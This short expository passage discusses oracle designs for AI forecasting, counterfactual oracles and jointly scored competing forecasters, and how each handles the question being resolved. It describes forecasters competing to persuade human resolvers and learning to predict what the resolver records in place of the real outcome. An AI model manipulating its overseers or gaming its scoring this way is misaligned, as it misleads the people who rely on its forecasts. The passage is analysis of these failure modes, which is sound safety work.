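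A counterfactual oracle needs an automatic resolver, because the hidden answer could influence a person who reads it while deciding how the event turned out. The developer therefore has to accept the resolver's mistakes. Joint scoring allows people to resolve the question, but they shouldn't know which competitor made which forecast. If one side can persuade them, the forecasters will compete to persuade them.

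Neither design makes the resolver more accurate. A counterfactual oracle still learns to forecast what the resolver will record. Two competing forecasters do too, because one that predicted the real event instead would score worse than a rival that predicted the record.
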